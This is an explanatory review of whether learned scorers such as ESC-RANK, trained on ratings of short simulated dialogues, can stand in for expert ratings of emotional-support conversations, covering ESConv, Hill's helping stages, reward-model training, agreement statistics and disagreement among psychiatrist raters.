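# Can models trained on short dialogues replace expert ratings of emotional-support conversations?

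## What is an emotional-support conversation, and how does a model learn to score one?

An emotional-support conversation is a dialogue in which a supporter, human or machine, tries to ease a seeker's distress and help with the problem behind it, such as a lost job or a falling-out with a friend. The supporter asks about the problem, offers comfort and perhaps suggests something to try. Researchers who build chatbots for the supporter's role need to compare how well they support people, but expert raters (people with clinical or counselling training) are slow and expensive. Some researchers therefore use a learned scorer, a model trained on human ratings or preferences to rate new dialogues. In *ESC-Eval*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the best-known one, ESC-RANK, on human annotations of simulated five-turn dialogues. A turn is one message from the seeker and the supporter's reply,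 and real support conversations usually have more than five.

### The ESConv dataset

Much of the field uses ESConv, a dataset that Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*. It was meant to reflect the help that friends, relatives and peers give each other, not professional counselling. The supporters were crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Of the 5,449 who applied, 425 passed the required tutorial and its quizzes. Before writing a message, the supporter picked one of eight strategies, such as asking a question, reflecting the seeker's feelings or making a suggestion. The seekers, also crowdworkers, began by describing a problem and rating the intensity of their emotion from 1 to 5. During the chat they gave the supporter one to five stars after every two new messages, and afterward they rated their emotion again.

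The 1,053 dialogues in the original paper average 29.8 utterances (single messages by either side), or about fifteen turns, and last 22.6 minutes on average. Liu and colleagues excluded conversations with fewer than 16 utterances, so a five-turn dialogue, which has ten, would have been too short to include. Other papers, including *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025), give the dataset's size as 1,300 dialogues rather than 1,053.

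Average distress fell from 4.04 before the chat to 2.14 after it. The fall is large, but Liu and colleagues selected for it by normally requiring an improvement of at least one point for a conversation to enter the dataset. They also had no comparison group of seekers who chatted without support. About a quarter of the conversations concerned past experiences, so their "before" ratings partly measured remembered distress. Even in this selected set, seekers' star ratings of their supporters depended on how far the conversation had got, with averages rising from 4.03 to 4.30 to 4.44 over three successive phases.

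### Hill's three stages, and why their order matters

The tutorial for ESConv's supporters drew on the helping skills model of Clara Hill, a psychologist who spent decades teaching beginners to counsel. Hill, Spangler and colleagues (2014), in *Training Undergraduate Students to Use Insight Skills*, set out its three stages:

- In exploration, the helper builds a relationship and gets the client to tell the story, through open questions, restatements and reflections of feeling.
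- In insight, the helper offers a new view of the problem, for instance by pointing out a contradiction or interpreting a motive.
- In action, the two work on what to change, and here information and direct guidance have their place.

Liu and colleagues replaced insight with "comforting" because reinterpreting another person's behaviour is difficult and risky for someone without much experience. Some later papers misreport this change. For example, *Constructing and applying a multi-turn psychological support dialogue corpus* attributes the sequence "Exploration—Comfort—Action" to Hill. The error matters for scoring because a rubric item for comfort rewards different behaviour from one for insight.

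The case for the order is mostly common sense. A supporter who does not yet know what is wrong can only give generic advice, and Liu and colleagues warn that a remark like "You could go for a walk to relax" may offend or even harm at that point. They also tested timing, somewhat indirectly, by comparing two versions of their chatbot. One predicted a suitable strategy from the dialogue so far, and the other picked strategies at random, in the same overall proportions as ESConv's supporters. People who chatted with both preferred the first by 56 to 36, with the rest tied. They also preferred it for exploring the problem (54 to 37) and for suggestions (48 to 27), though the statistical evidence for those two was weak, and the difference for comforting was not significant. However, a random strategy is also likely to suit the seeker's last message badly, so the test does not show whether people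 were responding to the order of the whole conversation or the fit of each reply.

*When Should Advice Be Given?* (Feng, 2014) reports a cleaner experiment, in which 572 American and 540 Chinese students each read one version of a conversation with a friend and rated the friend's advice on a seven-point scale. Only what came before and after the advice differed between versions. Advice that followed emotional support averaged 5.74, compared with 5.49 when the support came after the advice and 5.15 when there was none. Advice that followed questions about the problem averaged 5.76, compared with 5.15 when the questions came afterwards. These effects are small, and they come from imagined scenarios in which the student had asked for help and the advice was good. Feng suspects that they would be larger with clumsier or unsolicited advice.

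Feng's results do not support every detail of ESConv's order. Comforting first and asking questions second scored higher than the reverse (5.68 to 5.14), whereas ESConv puts exploration before comforting. Hill's own version conflicts less with this result, because her exploration stage already includes reflecting feelings. Feng's results, ESConv and Hill all support giving advice late. Hill has also loosened her scheme. The sixth edition of her textbook, by Hill, Chui and Gerstenblith (2024), moves from stages to goals, and Greer writes in a review of that edition that Hill now prefers to think of helping as a "fluid process". A scorer that penalized every departure from a fixed sequence would therefore contradict Hill's current view. It has to judge whether each step fits the conversation so far, so its input must include the earlier turns.

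### Training on ratings

Developers usually start from a pretrained language model, which converts the text of the dialogue into a long list of numbers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which an added layer takes the numbers computed at the last token (a word or piece of a word), multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results to produce the score. The score is meaningless until training adjusts the weights.

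With absolute ratings the target is simple: predict the number that the human gave. If $s_i$ is the human rating of dialogue $i$ and $\hat{s}_i$ the model's prediction, the loss over $N$ dialogues is the mean squared error,

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{s}_i - s_i)^2$$

Suppose a rater gave a dialogue a 4 and the model predicts 3.4. The error is 0.6, so the dialogue adds 0.36 to the sum of squared errors. A prediction of 1.4 would add 6.76, so large errors add far more to the sum than small ones. The training program calculates how changing each weight would affect the loss, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this over many batches of dialogues. The developer then checks the model's predictions on dialogues that were not used in training.

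Squared error matters for short dialogues because it pulls a model's predictions toward the middle when the text doesn't show what influenced the raters. Suppose the texts of ten dialogues give the model no usable way to tell them apart, and raters gave five of them a 2 and five a 4. Predicting 3 for all ten gives the smallest loss, even though no rater gave a 3.

### Training on preferences

Many people find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to put a number on either. A preference dataset records such choices, and the usual way to learn from them is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of replies A and B, then

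$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reply the human actually chose.

Suppose the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a human prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69. If the human chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, about 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. At a gap of 2.0, the probability would be 0.88 and the loss 0.13. If the human chose B when the gap was 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.31, about 1.17, and training narrows the gap with a correction more than twice as strong.

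The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both leaves the prediction unchanged. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls such a model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device". A reply with a Bradley-Terry score of 1.2 would probably be preferred to one with a score of 0.4, but both could be poor or even unsafe. Someone who wants to know whether a support chatbot meets a minimum standard would first need to tie the scores to known cases.

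Ratings also lose information. Wang and colleagues collected ratings and preferences for the same pairs of chatbot answers. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Models trained on the two formats performed similarly on RewardBench, a general test of whether a scorer picks the better of two answers. The model trained on helpfulness ratings reached 93.0%, and the plain Bradley-Terry model, trained on preferences, reached 91.5%. A version trained first on ratings and then on preferences, with more weight on strong preferences, reached 93.7%. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the comparison on the same data with many starting models and found a large advantage for ratings. These results are for general assistants and may not carry over to emotional support, where raters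 could well use a five-point scale less consistently.

Either kind of scorer becomes a reward model when a developer uses its output to train or select another model's replies.

### What an LLM judge does differently

An LLM judge is not trained on ratings. Instead, a developer prompts a general language model with instructions, a rubric and one or more dialogues, and the model returns a grade or a verdict. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints a well-known prompt that instructs the model to compare two answers briefly before giving a verdict, and to ignore their order and length. In *ESC-Judge*, Madani and Srihari (2025) built such a judge for whole support transcripts, with a rubric based on Hill's three stages.

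A learned scorer takes its standard from rated examples, including raters' habits that nobody wrote down, and it can go wrong on dialogues unlike those examples. An LLM judge relies on the rubric and on what its general training taught it about good support. Its developer can change the rubric in an afternoon, but has no ratings in the process to bring the judge's scores closer to experts' views. Generative reward models fall between the two. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trains models that first write a critique of a reply and then derive a score from it.

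### Four things that a score can be about

Scoring a conversation can refer to quite different tasks. Suppose a seeker and a supporter talk for fifteen turns about a bullying manager. In turn 3, the supporter advises the seeker to confront the manager, but doesn't ask what happened until turn 8. By turn 12, the two have worked out a better plan.

A rater may judge a single reply in light of the turns before it, such as the advice in turn 3 after reading turns 1 and 2. *ESC-Skills* (2026) does this with a rubric from 1 to 5 for qualities such as empathy and helpfulness, and *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) combines four such ratings of a reply into a training reward. A rater who sees only these turns can catch the hasty advice but cannot know that the supporter later makes up for it.

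An excerpt from a longer dialogue, such as turns 6 to 10, shows several exchanges in a row. The question in turn 8 now looks like sound exploration because the excerpt leaves out the advice that came too early. The excerpt also leaves out the ending.

ESC-RANK learned from short but complete dialogues. Unlike an excerpt of the same length, a complete dialogue has both an opening and a close. But a supporter with only five turns has to hurry, so giving advice in turn 3 may be reasonable.

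A rater who reads the full conversation, all fifteen turns, can weigh the poor start against the repair. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026), three professional annotators ranked complete dialogues from three systems, with GPT-5 playing the seeker. Counselling can also last weeks, and *PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on material that spans six sessions.

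Scores for one of these units can't simply be added up to get a score for another. For example, fifteen replies can each deserve a 4 even if the conversation as a whole never gets past asking questions.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers judge a scorer by comparing its ratings with human ones, whatever the unit being rated, and the result can depend on which statistic they use. In this invented example, an expert and two scorers rate six dialogues from 1 to 5. The generous scorer always gives one point more than the expert, and the flat scorer gives every dialogue a 3.

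| Rater | Dialogue 1 | Dialogue 2 | Dialogue 3 | Dialogue 4 | Dialogue 5 | Dialogue 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Generous scorer | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Flat scorer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Exact accuracy is the share of dialogues on which two ratings are identical. The generous scorer gets 0% and the flat scorer 33%.

Accuracy within one point also counts a score as correct if it is one point away from the expert's rating. Both scorers get 100%, although one of them ignores the dialogues. High accuracy by this measure is very easy to get on a five-point scale, especially when the expert's ratings cluster in the middle.

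Weighted kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept the same overall mix of ratings but assigned them to dialogues at random. It counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. With the common quadratic weights, which square the distance between ratings, the generous scorer gets 0.57 and the flat scorer gets 0.

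The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between dialogues rather than from differences between raters or noise. It has several versions. The absolute-agreement version counts a constant offset as error, so the generous scorer gets 0.62. The consistency version ignores the offset, so the same scorer gets 1. The flat scorer gets 0 on both. Readers therefore need to know which version a paper reports.

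Rank correlation, usually Spearman's or Kendall's, compares only the order in which two raters place the dialogues. The generous scorer gets a perfect 1. The statistic is undefined for the flat scorer, which gives every dialogue the same rating and so doesn't put them in any order.

So the generous scorer is useless for deciding which dialogues fall below a 3, and ideal for deciding which of two dialogues is better.

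### Reliability and validity

When both sets of ratings come from people, the same statistics measure inter-rater reliability, which is how closely independent raters agree when scoring the same material. The result depends heavily on which material is kept. In the preference data of Wang and colleagues, the weighted kappa of the raw judgements was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 when they kept only the three most similar judgements per pair and dropped the pairs on which even those were far apart. It reached 0.878 when they also removed the pairs without a clear winner. The entire increase came from removing data. This filtering is sensible for training, because a model learns little from contested pairs, but a scorer that does well on the remaining pairs has been tested only on the easier cases.

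A score is valid if it measures what people use it to measure, and raters can agree on scores that aren't valid. For example, two raters who both reward warm wording may agree almost perfectly while overlooking that the supporter gave advice before asking about the problem. A model trained on their ratings will reproduce the oversight and still agree closely with them. Detecting this error requires evidence other than the ratings. ESConv contains one candidate, the seeker's own rating of distress before and after the chat. But this doesn't measure quite what an expert judges, because a supporter can do everything Hill's model recommends without the seeker feeling better soon afterward.

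## How was ESC-RANK built, and what did its test show?

Zhao and colleagues built ESC-RANK as the last part of ESC-Eval, a project whose main aim was to replace the people who play someone in distress when researchers test a support chatbot. Until then, researchers had mostly compared a chatbot's replies with those in an existing dialogue, which penalizes good replies that use different words, or had asked people to play the seeker, which is slow and expensive. In ESC-Eval, a language model plays the seeker and human annotators rate the dialogues. Zhao and colleagues trained ESC-RANK on those ratings so that later chatbots could go through the same test without annotators.

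The work dates from 2024, so its chatbots and the GPT-4 model used as the rival scorer are now several generations old. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well current chatbots give support or how well current LLM judges rate it. The design matters more because it determined what ESC-RANK could learn.

### Role cards and a simulated seeker

ESC-Eval gives each simulated seeker a role card, a short text that describes the person's problem and, where known, their age, gender and occupation. GPT-4 extracted 5,696 cards from seven datasets, five in English and two in Chinese. The datasets included ESConv, Reddit posts and dialogues written by ChatGPT. GPT-4 then discarded cards that described a feeling but no event behind it, and human checkers discarded more, which left 2,801.

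Crowdworkers sorted these cards into 37 kinds of problem and graded their quality. A high-quality card had to describe an event, its cause and its consequences. In one, the seeker reported a neighbour's dog for attacking the seeker's dog. The neighbour lost the apartment as a result, and now the other residents shun the seeker. Because human ratings are expensive, Zhao and colleagues used only the 655 high-quality cards (331 in English and 324 in Chinese) in the main experiment.

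ESC-Role, the model that plays the seeker, is a version of the open model Qwen1.5-14B-Chat tuned on about 14,000 role-play dialogues. Of these, 3,390 were support conversations paired with a card, drawn from three datasets, two of which ChatGPT had generated. Human raters compared ESC-Role with GPT-4 and with Baichuan-NPC, a commercial role-playing model. On a ten-point scale, ESC-Role averaged 9.0 in Chinese and 9.6 in English, while GPT-4's best results under various prompts were 8.1 and 9.0. A typical fault of the other two models was that the seeker's distress vanished after two or three turns.

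The rubric for this comparison gave full marks for emotional consistency only if the seeker's feelings barely changed, on the reasoning that real people seldom change much in a few turns. That is sensible for a five-turn dialogue, but it also means ESC-RANK probably learned from very few dialogues in which the seeker ended up feeling clearly better, whatever the supporter did.

### Fourteen chatbots and 59,654 ratings

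ESC-Role talked to 14 chatbots. Two were OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT, six were open general-purpose models such as Llama 3 and Vicuna, and six were models tuned for emotional support or counselling. Each dialogue lasted five turns. All 14 chatbots took part in English and 12 of them in Chinese, which makes 8,522 dialogues. Annotators rated every dialogue from 0 to 4 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What a dialogue needs for a 4 |
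|---|---|
| Fluency | Easy to read, logically coherent and very well expressed |
| Expression | Varied in form and rich in content |
| Empathy | Friendly, very human-like consolation, with help in analysing the emotions |
| Information | Many suggestions, all of them effective |
| Humanoid | No apparent difference from a human friend |
| Skill | All five of these: empathy, information, hope, a sense of importance, and necessary advice or "bright spots" |
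| Overall | The rater would use the assistant and recommend it to friends |

The 59,654 ratings that Zhao and colleagues report work out to exactly seven for each of the 8,522 dialogues, or one per dimension, so the dataset has no second rating to compare each score with.

Some of these items are scored almost by counting. A supporter who makes fewer than five suggestions can get at most a 3 for information, even if all of them are very effective. In a five-turn dialogue, that pushes chatbots toward roughly one suggestion per turn. For the humanoid score, one or two traces of a machine noticed by the rater earn a 3, more than two earn a 2, and a structured reply earns a 1. The skill score is the number of listed elements that appear, minus one. None of the seven items covers whether the supporter found out what was wrong before giving advice. A rater could mark down a supporter under "overall"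 for advising too soon, but the rubric didn't require it.

The wording also has errors. The description of a 3 for expression is identical to that of a 3 for fluency, and a 0 for humanoid has the same description as a 0 for expression. Annotators must have settled on their own interpretation of these levels, which ESC-RANK would then have learned.

The top rank in English depended on the humanoid item. ChatCounselor, a model tuned on real counselling material, had the highest average, 65.3 out of 100, just ahead of ChatGPT with 64.1. Without the humanoid scores, ChatGPT leads by 68.6 to 65.3. In Chinese, a support model called EmoLLM ranks first either way.

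### Who gave the ratings

Of the 14 annotators, two had a background in psychology or mental health and one in computer science. The other eleven came from the humanities and social sciences, including law, sociology and history. Three were doctoral candidates and the rest were master's students. All were proficient in English, but none was a native speaker. At most two of the 14 could have counted as experts, although Madani and Srihari describe ESC-RANK as a model trained to approximate "expert scores".

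Ten annotators did the first round of scoring in two weeks, or about 850 dialogues each and about 60 a day without a day off. Five other people then reviewed the scores over another two weeks. Such a review can catch careless mistakes, but someone who approves or corrects an existing score isn't an independent second rater. Zhao and colleagues don't report inter-rater reliability, which can't be calculated from one score per item.

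This gap makes ESC-RANK's accuracy hard to interpret. A scorer that matches an annotator 71% of the time is almost as good as another annotator if two annotators working separately would give the same score 75% of the time, but far worse if they would do so 95% of the time. Agreement might also differ a lot between dimensions, since the "overall" score depends on personal liking and the fluency score does not.

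### The results by dimension

Zhao and colleagues made ESC-RANK by tuning InternLM2-7B-Chat, another open model, on a random 70% of the annotated data. They set aside 10% for validation (checking the model during development) and 20% for the final test. On the test set, they compared ESC-RANK with GPT-4 and the untuned InternLM2, which both received written scoring instructions but no training on the ratings. The table shows the percentage of scores that matched the annotators', exactly or within one point. Each cell has one figure for each of the two languages, and the bottom row averages the seven dimensions.

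| Dimension | ESC-RANK, exact | GPT-4, exact | Untuned InternLM2, exact | ESC-RANK, within one | GPT-4, within one | Untuned InternLM2, within one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 88 / 82 | 36 / 26 | 32 / 17 | 100 / 99 | 96 / 89 | 93 / 73 |
| Expression | 66 / 68 | 61 / 66 | 27 / 26 | 99 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 55 / 56 |
| Empathy | 70 / 77 | 41 / 48 | 19 / 15 | 99 / 99 | 89 / 94 | 81 / 85 |
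| Information | 75 / 77 | 56 / 68 | 36 / 33 | 99 / 99 | 94 / 98 | 84 / 88 |
| Skill | 80 / 69 | 28 / 39 | 32 / 28 | 97 / 100 | 82 / 92 | 85 / 91 |
| Humanoid | 58 / 71 | 1 / 3 | 23 / 26 | 99 / 98 | 32 / 35 | 52 / 67 |
| Overall | 58 / 55 | 2 / 2 | 8 / 6 | 99 / 99 | 15 / 17 | 48 / 46 |
| Average | 71 / 71 | 32 / 36 | 25 / 21 | 99 / 99 | 72 / 75 | 71 / 72 |

(For untuned InternLM2 within one point, the paper prints averages of 80 and 77, which don't match its own figures for the seven dimensions.)

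Training on the ratings clearly improved ESC-RANK. The model it started from was right about as often as a random guess, but after training it matched the annotators on most scores. It did best on fluency and worst on "overall", the score that someone choosing between chatbots would probably look at first.

The paper's abstract reports a 35-point lead over GPT-4, but the lead varies widely by dimension. It is only two to five points for expression, but more than 50 for humanoid and overall. Without these two dimensions, the average lead falls to between 25 and 31 points. The lead is so large on these two because GPT-4 matched the annotators only 1 to 3% of the time. Random guessing among five scores would match 20% of the time, so GPT-4's scores must be off in a consistent direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 gives high marks to text resembling its own, while people immediately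 recognise bullet-pointed advice as machine writing.

That may be right, but a consistent offset is easy to fix and, as with the generous scorer described earlier, does not necessarily change the ranking. GPT-4 had never seen how these annotators used the scale, whereas ESC-RANK had trained on tens of thousands of their scores. A rank correlation would have shown how much of ESC-RANK's lead came from better judgement rather than from knowing the annotators' habits, but Zhao and colleagues report only the two accuracy figures.

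### Why 99% within one point says little

A scorer that always gives the middle score is within one point of every rating except the lowest and the highest. So being within one point 99% of the time is impressive only if annotators often used the ends of the scale, and the paper does not report how often they did.

Converted back to the 0–4 scale, the chatbots' average empathy scores all lie between 2.6 and 3.0, so a scorer that always answered 3 might do well. In an invented example, annotators give a 3 to 65% of dialogues, a 2 to 25%, a 4 to 7% and a 1 to 3%, for an average of about 2.8. Always answering 3 would be exactly right 65% of the time and within one point 97% of the time. For empathy, ESC-RANK is exactly right 70 to 77% of the time and within one point 99% of the time. The real distribution may be wider, which would make ESC-RANK's achievement larger, but readers can't tell without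 the constant-answer baseline.

Accuracy within one point is a forgiving measure. Untuned InternLM2 matched the annotators' empathy scores exactly in only 15 to 19% of cases, worse than random guessing, but was within one point in 81 to 85%. The measure also ignores differences that matter in practice. On the "overall" item, a 1 means the rater has no particular feelings about the assistant and a 2 means they might use it again, but a scorer can confuse the two every time and still reach 100%.

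Zhao and colleagues defend the tolerance by arguing that human scores don't always have clear boundaries. That is a fair reason to allow small errors, but the result still needs a baseline. Weighted kappa would have penalized small errors less than large ones and corrected for chance agreement.

### The same chatbots and cards in training and test

The random split causes a different problem because the training and test sets share cards and chatbots. Every English card appears in 14 dialogues, one per chatbot. For each English dialogue in the test set, the training set contains on average about nine of the other 13 dialogues with the same card and about 230 other English dialogues with the same chatbot. ESC-RANK was therefore tested on hardly any unfamiliar problems and no unfamiliar chatbots. The same annotators also scored the dialogues in both sets.

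Familiarity with the chatbots could help a scorer a great deal, because some chatbots got much the same score every time or differed sharply from others. On the humanoid item in English, the general-purpose model WizardLM2 averaged 1.0, the score the rubric gives structured replies, while ChatCounselor averaged 2.6. In both languages, every general-purpose chatbot scored below 1.7 on this item and every support model scored above 2.4. A scorer that had learned to recognise each chatbot's style could therefore do quite well on it without judging any single conversation. The same shortcut could work for fluency in English, where the Chinese-trained model SoulChat averaged 1.0 and most of the others averaged about 3.

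None of this proves that ESC-RANK works that way. It may have learned features of good support that carry over to any chatbot. But its stated purpose was to score future models, and the test measured its performance on an easier task, scoring new dialogues between chatbots and seekers that had also appeared in training. Keeping some chatbots out of training entirely would have brought the test closer to that purpose.

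The question is more pressing for newer chatbots. In 2024, a reply could be recognized as machine-written by phrases such as "As a large language model" or by a numbered list after one sentence of sympathy. Recent models may not produce these signs, or may produce them only when the developer wants them. ESC-RANK's training data includes no annotator ratings of such replies.

### The correlation study tested the role-play, not ESC-RANK

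A second experiment in ESC-Eval tested whether its procedure, in which ESC-Role chats with each bot and people rate the transcript, gives similar results to having people do both. Zhao and colleagues took 20 cases from ESConv and five of the chatbots. Human evaluators played the seeker, chatted with each bot and rated it afterwards. The experiment did not use ESC-RANK, so it is not a test of the scorer.

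The average score from the role-play procedure had a Spearman correlation of 0.46 with the average score from the evaluators who had done the chatting. Its correlation was 0.09 with those evaluators' empathy rating and about zero with their fluency rating. The annotators' empathy scores for the role-play dialogues also had a correlation of only 0.05 with the evaluators' empathy scores. The two groups agreed much more on suggestions, where their scores had a correlation of 0.59.

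Zhao and colleagues have a plausible explanation for this pattern. People who only pretend to be distressed don't need comfort, so they pay more attention to whether the chatbot gives useful advice. If so, the low figure for empathy may be due as much to the human benchmark as to the simulation. They also point out that most of the chatbots were good at comforting, so there was little variation to correlate.

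In the same study, the humanoid scores correlated negatively (−0.30) with the evaluators' average, so the trait that put ChatCounselor ahead of ChatGPT in the main experiment was associated with lower ratings from people who had used the chatbots. ESC-Eval had the highest positive correlation with the evaluators' average, but a crude measure of vocabulary called Distinct-2 had a stronger negative one (−0.73). Distinct-2 is the share of word pairs in a text that aren't repeats, and it tends to fall as texts get longer. With its sign reversed, it would have predicted the evaluators' ratings better than the whole role-play procedure did. The study included only five chatbots, so one or two that wrote long replies could have produced this result, but the small sample also limits the evidence for ESC-Eval.

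### The objection about "five utterances"

Madani and Srihari, who built ESC-Judge to compare longer transcripts, object that ESC-RANK was trained on dialogues of only "five utterances", too short for judging a whole support conversation. They also object that ESC-Eval's role cards leave out traits that affect how a person responds to help.

The number is wrong. The dialogues had five turns, or about ten utterances, and were complete rather than excerpts. Zhao and colleagues prompted the GPT-4 seekers to spread their troubles over about five turns and finish within those turns.

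The objection is still a good one with the corrected number, since ESConv's dialogues are on average about three times as long. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* similarly argues that evaluations in the field often rely on short, static dialogues and miss how a person's emotional state develops.

The five-turn length of the dialogues also affects the standard that ESC-RANK learned. A supporter who spends all five turns on careful questions gets a low score for information. If ESC-RANK applied that standard to a fifteen-turn conversation, it could favour a supporter who rushes. The published test can't show whether it does, because every test dialogue also had five turns.

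### What later researchers kept

Later work has reused parts of ESC-Eval without ESC-RANK. In *PEER*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested their support model on ESC-Eval's scenarios, with ESC-Role as the seeker and five turns per dialogue. They averaged scores from two LLM judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, dropping the skill and overall dimensions and adding safety. They checked the judges against 200 samples annotated by hand and found their accuracy acceptable. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) uses ESC-Eval's definitions of empathy, information and humanoid, nearly word for word, in a prompt for GPT-4o-mini.

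Heo, Jin and Jo (2026) did retest ESC-Role in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*. They built a new simulated seeker from 11,066 Reddit conversations, with settings for traits such as resistance to advice and willingness to open up. Three graduate students in clinical psychology compared pairs of ten-turn dialogues and could declare a tie. They preferred the new simulator to ESC-Role in 80% of cases for natural language, and in 68% each for authenticity and psychological plausibility. The comparison somewhat favoured the new simulator because the seekers' problems came from Reddit, as did its training data.

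The more important finding is that chatbots scored higher when the simulated seeker was cooperative. When Heo and colleagues tested seven chatbots with cooperative simulators, including ESC-Role, all of them scored high on support skills, with small gaps between them. With the new simulator, the scores dropped sharply and the ranking changed. Chatbots kept apologizing to resistant seekers and kept asking questions of seekers who barely answered. GPT-4o-mini gave these scores, so the drop might have reflected a bias against unpleasant conversations. To check this, two clinical psychology students rated 60 dialogues from the new simulator and from ESC-Judge's cooperative one. Their ratings also dropped on all five support skills, and on four of them the drop was larger than in GPT-4o-mini's scores.

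All of ESC-RANK's training dialogues had ESC-Role as the seeker, so they probably include few supporters struggling with someone who rejects advice or hardly replies. This is a second gap in the training data, besides the dialogues' short length. The two are related, because a seeker's resistance often takes more than five turns to appear and be overcome.

### What ESC-RANK can still do

A developer whose chatbot is similar to those in the study could use ESC-RANK to compare two versions of it. Each version would talk to ESC-Role, which plays the seeker, using the same role cards and five turns per dialogue. Random errors in single scores partly cancel out over several hundred dialogues, so a clear fall in fluency or in the number of useful suggestions would be worth investigating. Comparing models within one family is safer than comparing them across families, where ESC-RANK may be responding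 to a familiar style. Zhao and colleagues also warn that ESC-Role, which is built on Qwen, may be biased when it talks to other Qwen models.

Ranking different chatbots is riskier because Zhao and colleagues don't report ESC-RANK's system-level agreement, meaning whether it puts chatbots in the same order as human raters do. They could have measured this by averaging its test scores for each of the 14 chatbots and comparing the resulting order with the annotators'. Anyone who wants to use ESC-RANK on a recent chatbot should first have people rate a sample of that chatbot's dialogues, then compare ESC-RANK's accuracy on the sample with that of a scorer that always gives the most common rating.

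## How good a target are expert ratings?

At most two of ESC-RANK's 14 annotators could have counted as experts, so an obvious improvement would be to train a scorer on clinicians' ratings. That would help only if clinicians largely agree with each other and give high ratings to the conversations that help the people seeking support. The evidence on both points is mixed.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

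The most discouraging results on agreement come from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales and discussing practice ratings. They then rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each one.

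Even so, agreement was poor. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly the reply sets out the limits of an AI) to 0.295 for active listening. Jafari and colleagues follow a convention that classes anything below 0.40 as poor. With all eight factors pooled, the correlation was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in the ratings came from differences between the replies. Psychiatrists also disagree when they diagnose patients in person. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the current American diagnostic manual in which kappas ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

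The psychiatrists disagreed partly because some were consistently stricter than others. Psychiatrist A gave an average of 4.19, B 3.76 and C 3.64. The gap was widest on boundaries, where A averaged 3.82 and C 2.13. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this factor. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was negative for boundaries (−0.203). Jafari and colleagues infer that when one rater scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But a constant gap in strictness can make alpha negative by itself. The intraclass correlation was slightly positive, and such a gap can't change its sign. The simpler explanation is that C barely distinguished between replies. C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4, hardly more than the 92% of all replies that C gave a 2.

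Jafari and colleagues then interviewed each psychiatrist for about an hour. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that couldn't, even if they offered little. B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because someone who gets a safe but cold reply may close the chat and never try again. C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which the AI can't know, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A required only that the reply suggest professional help and not pose as therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the results reflect coherent but incompatible clinical outlooks, not carelessness or misunderstanding.

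The interviews explain the boundaries ratings well. The case is weaker for the other factors because only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so the effect of the outlook cannot be separated from that person's marking habits. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so how consistently each one rated is also unknown. C gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm (4.73 and 4.78), which Jafari and colleagues interpret as C seeing the most danger. But their rubric defines 5 as the best score on every factor, which would mean that C thought the replies almost harmless.

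Disagreement also varied by topic. Jafari and colleagues measured it as the average distance of the ratings from their mean, which was 0.598 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. They describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, although disagreement was marginally higher, at 0.602, for replies that might reinforce hallucinations. The differences are modest. Disagreement was 0.14 points higher for suicide than for ADHD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26. Still, a developer would want the ratings to be most dependable on topics where a bad reply could lead to someone's death.

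### Where experts agree more

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) found much better agreement in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. Three experts rated 200 text conversations on 21 qualities from four rating schemes, and the median weighted kappa between experts was 0.58. They agreed best on qualities they could point to in the text, such as practical advice (0.77), questions that explore the problem (0.76) and encouragement to say more (0.69). They agreed less on whether the supporter had shown understanding (0.43 in one scheme and 0.29 in another). Kumar and colleagues suspect that raters have to guess at intentions that a transcript doesn't show when they score items like these.

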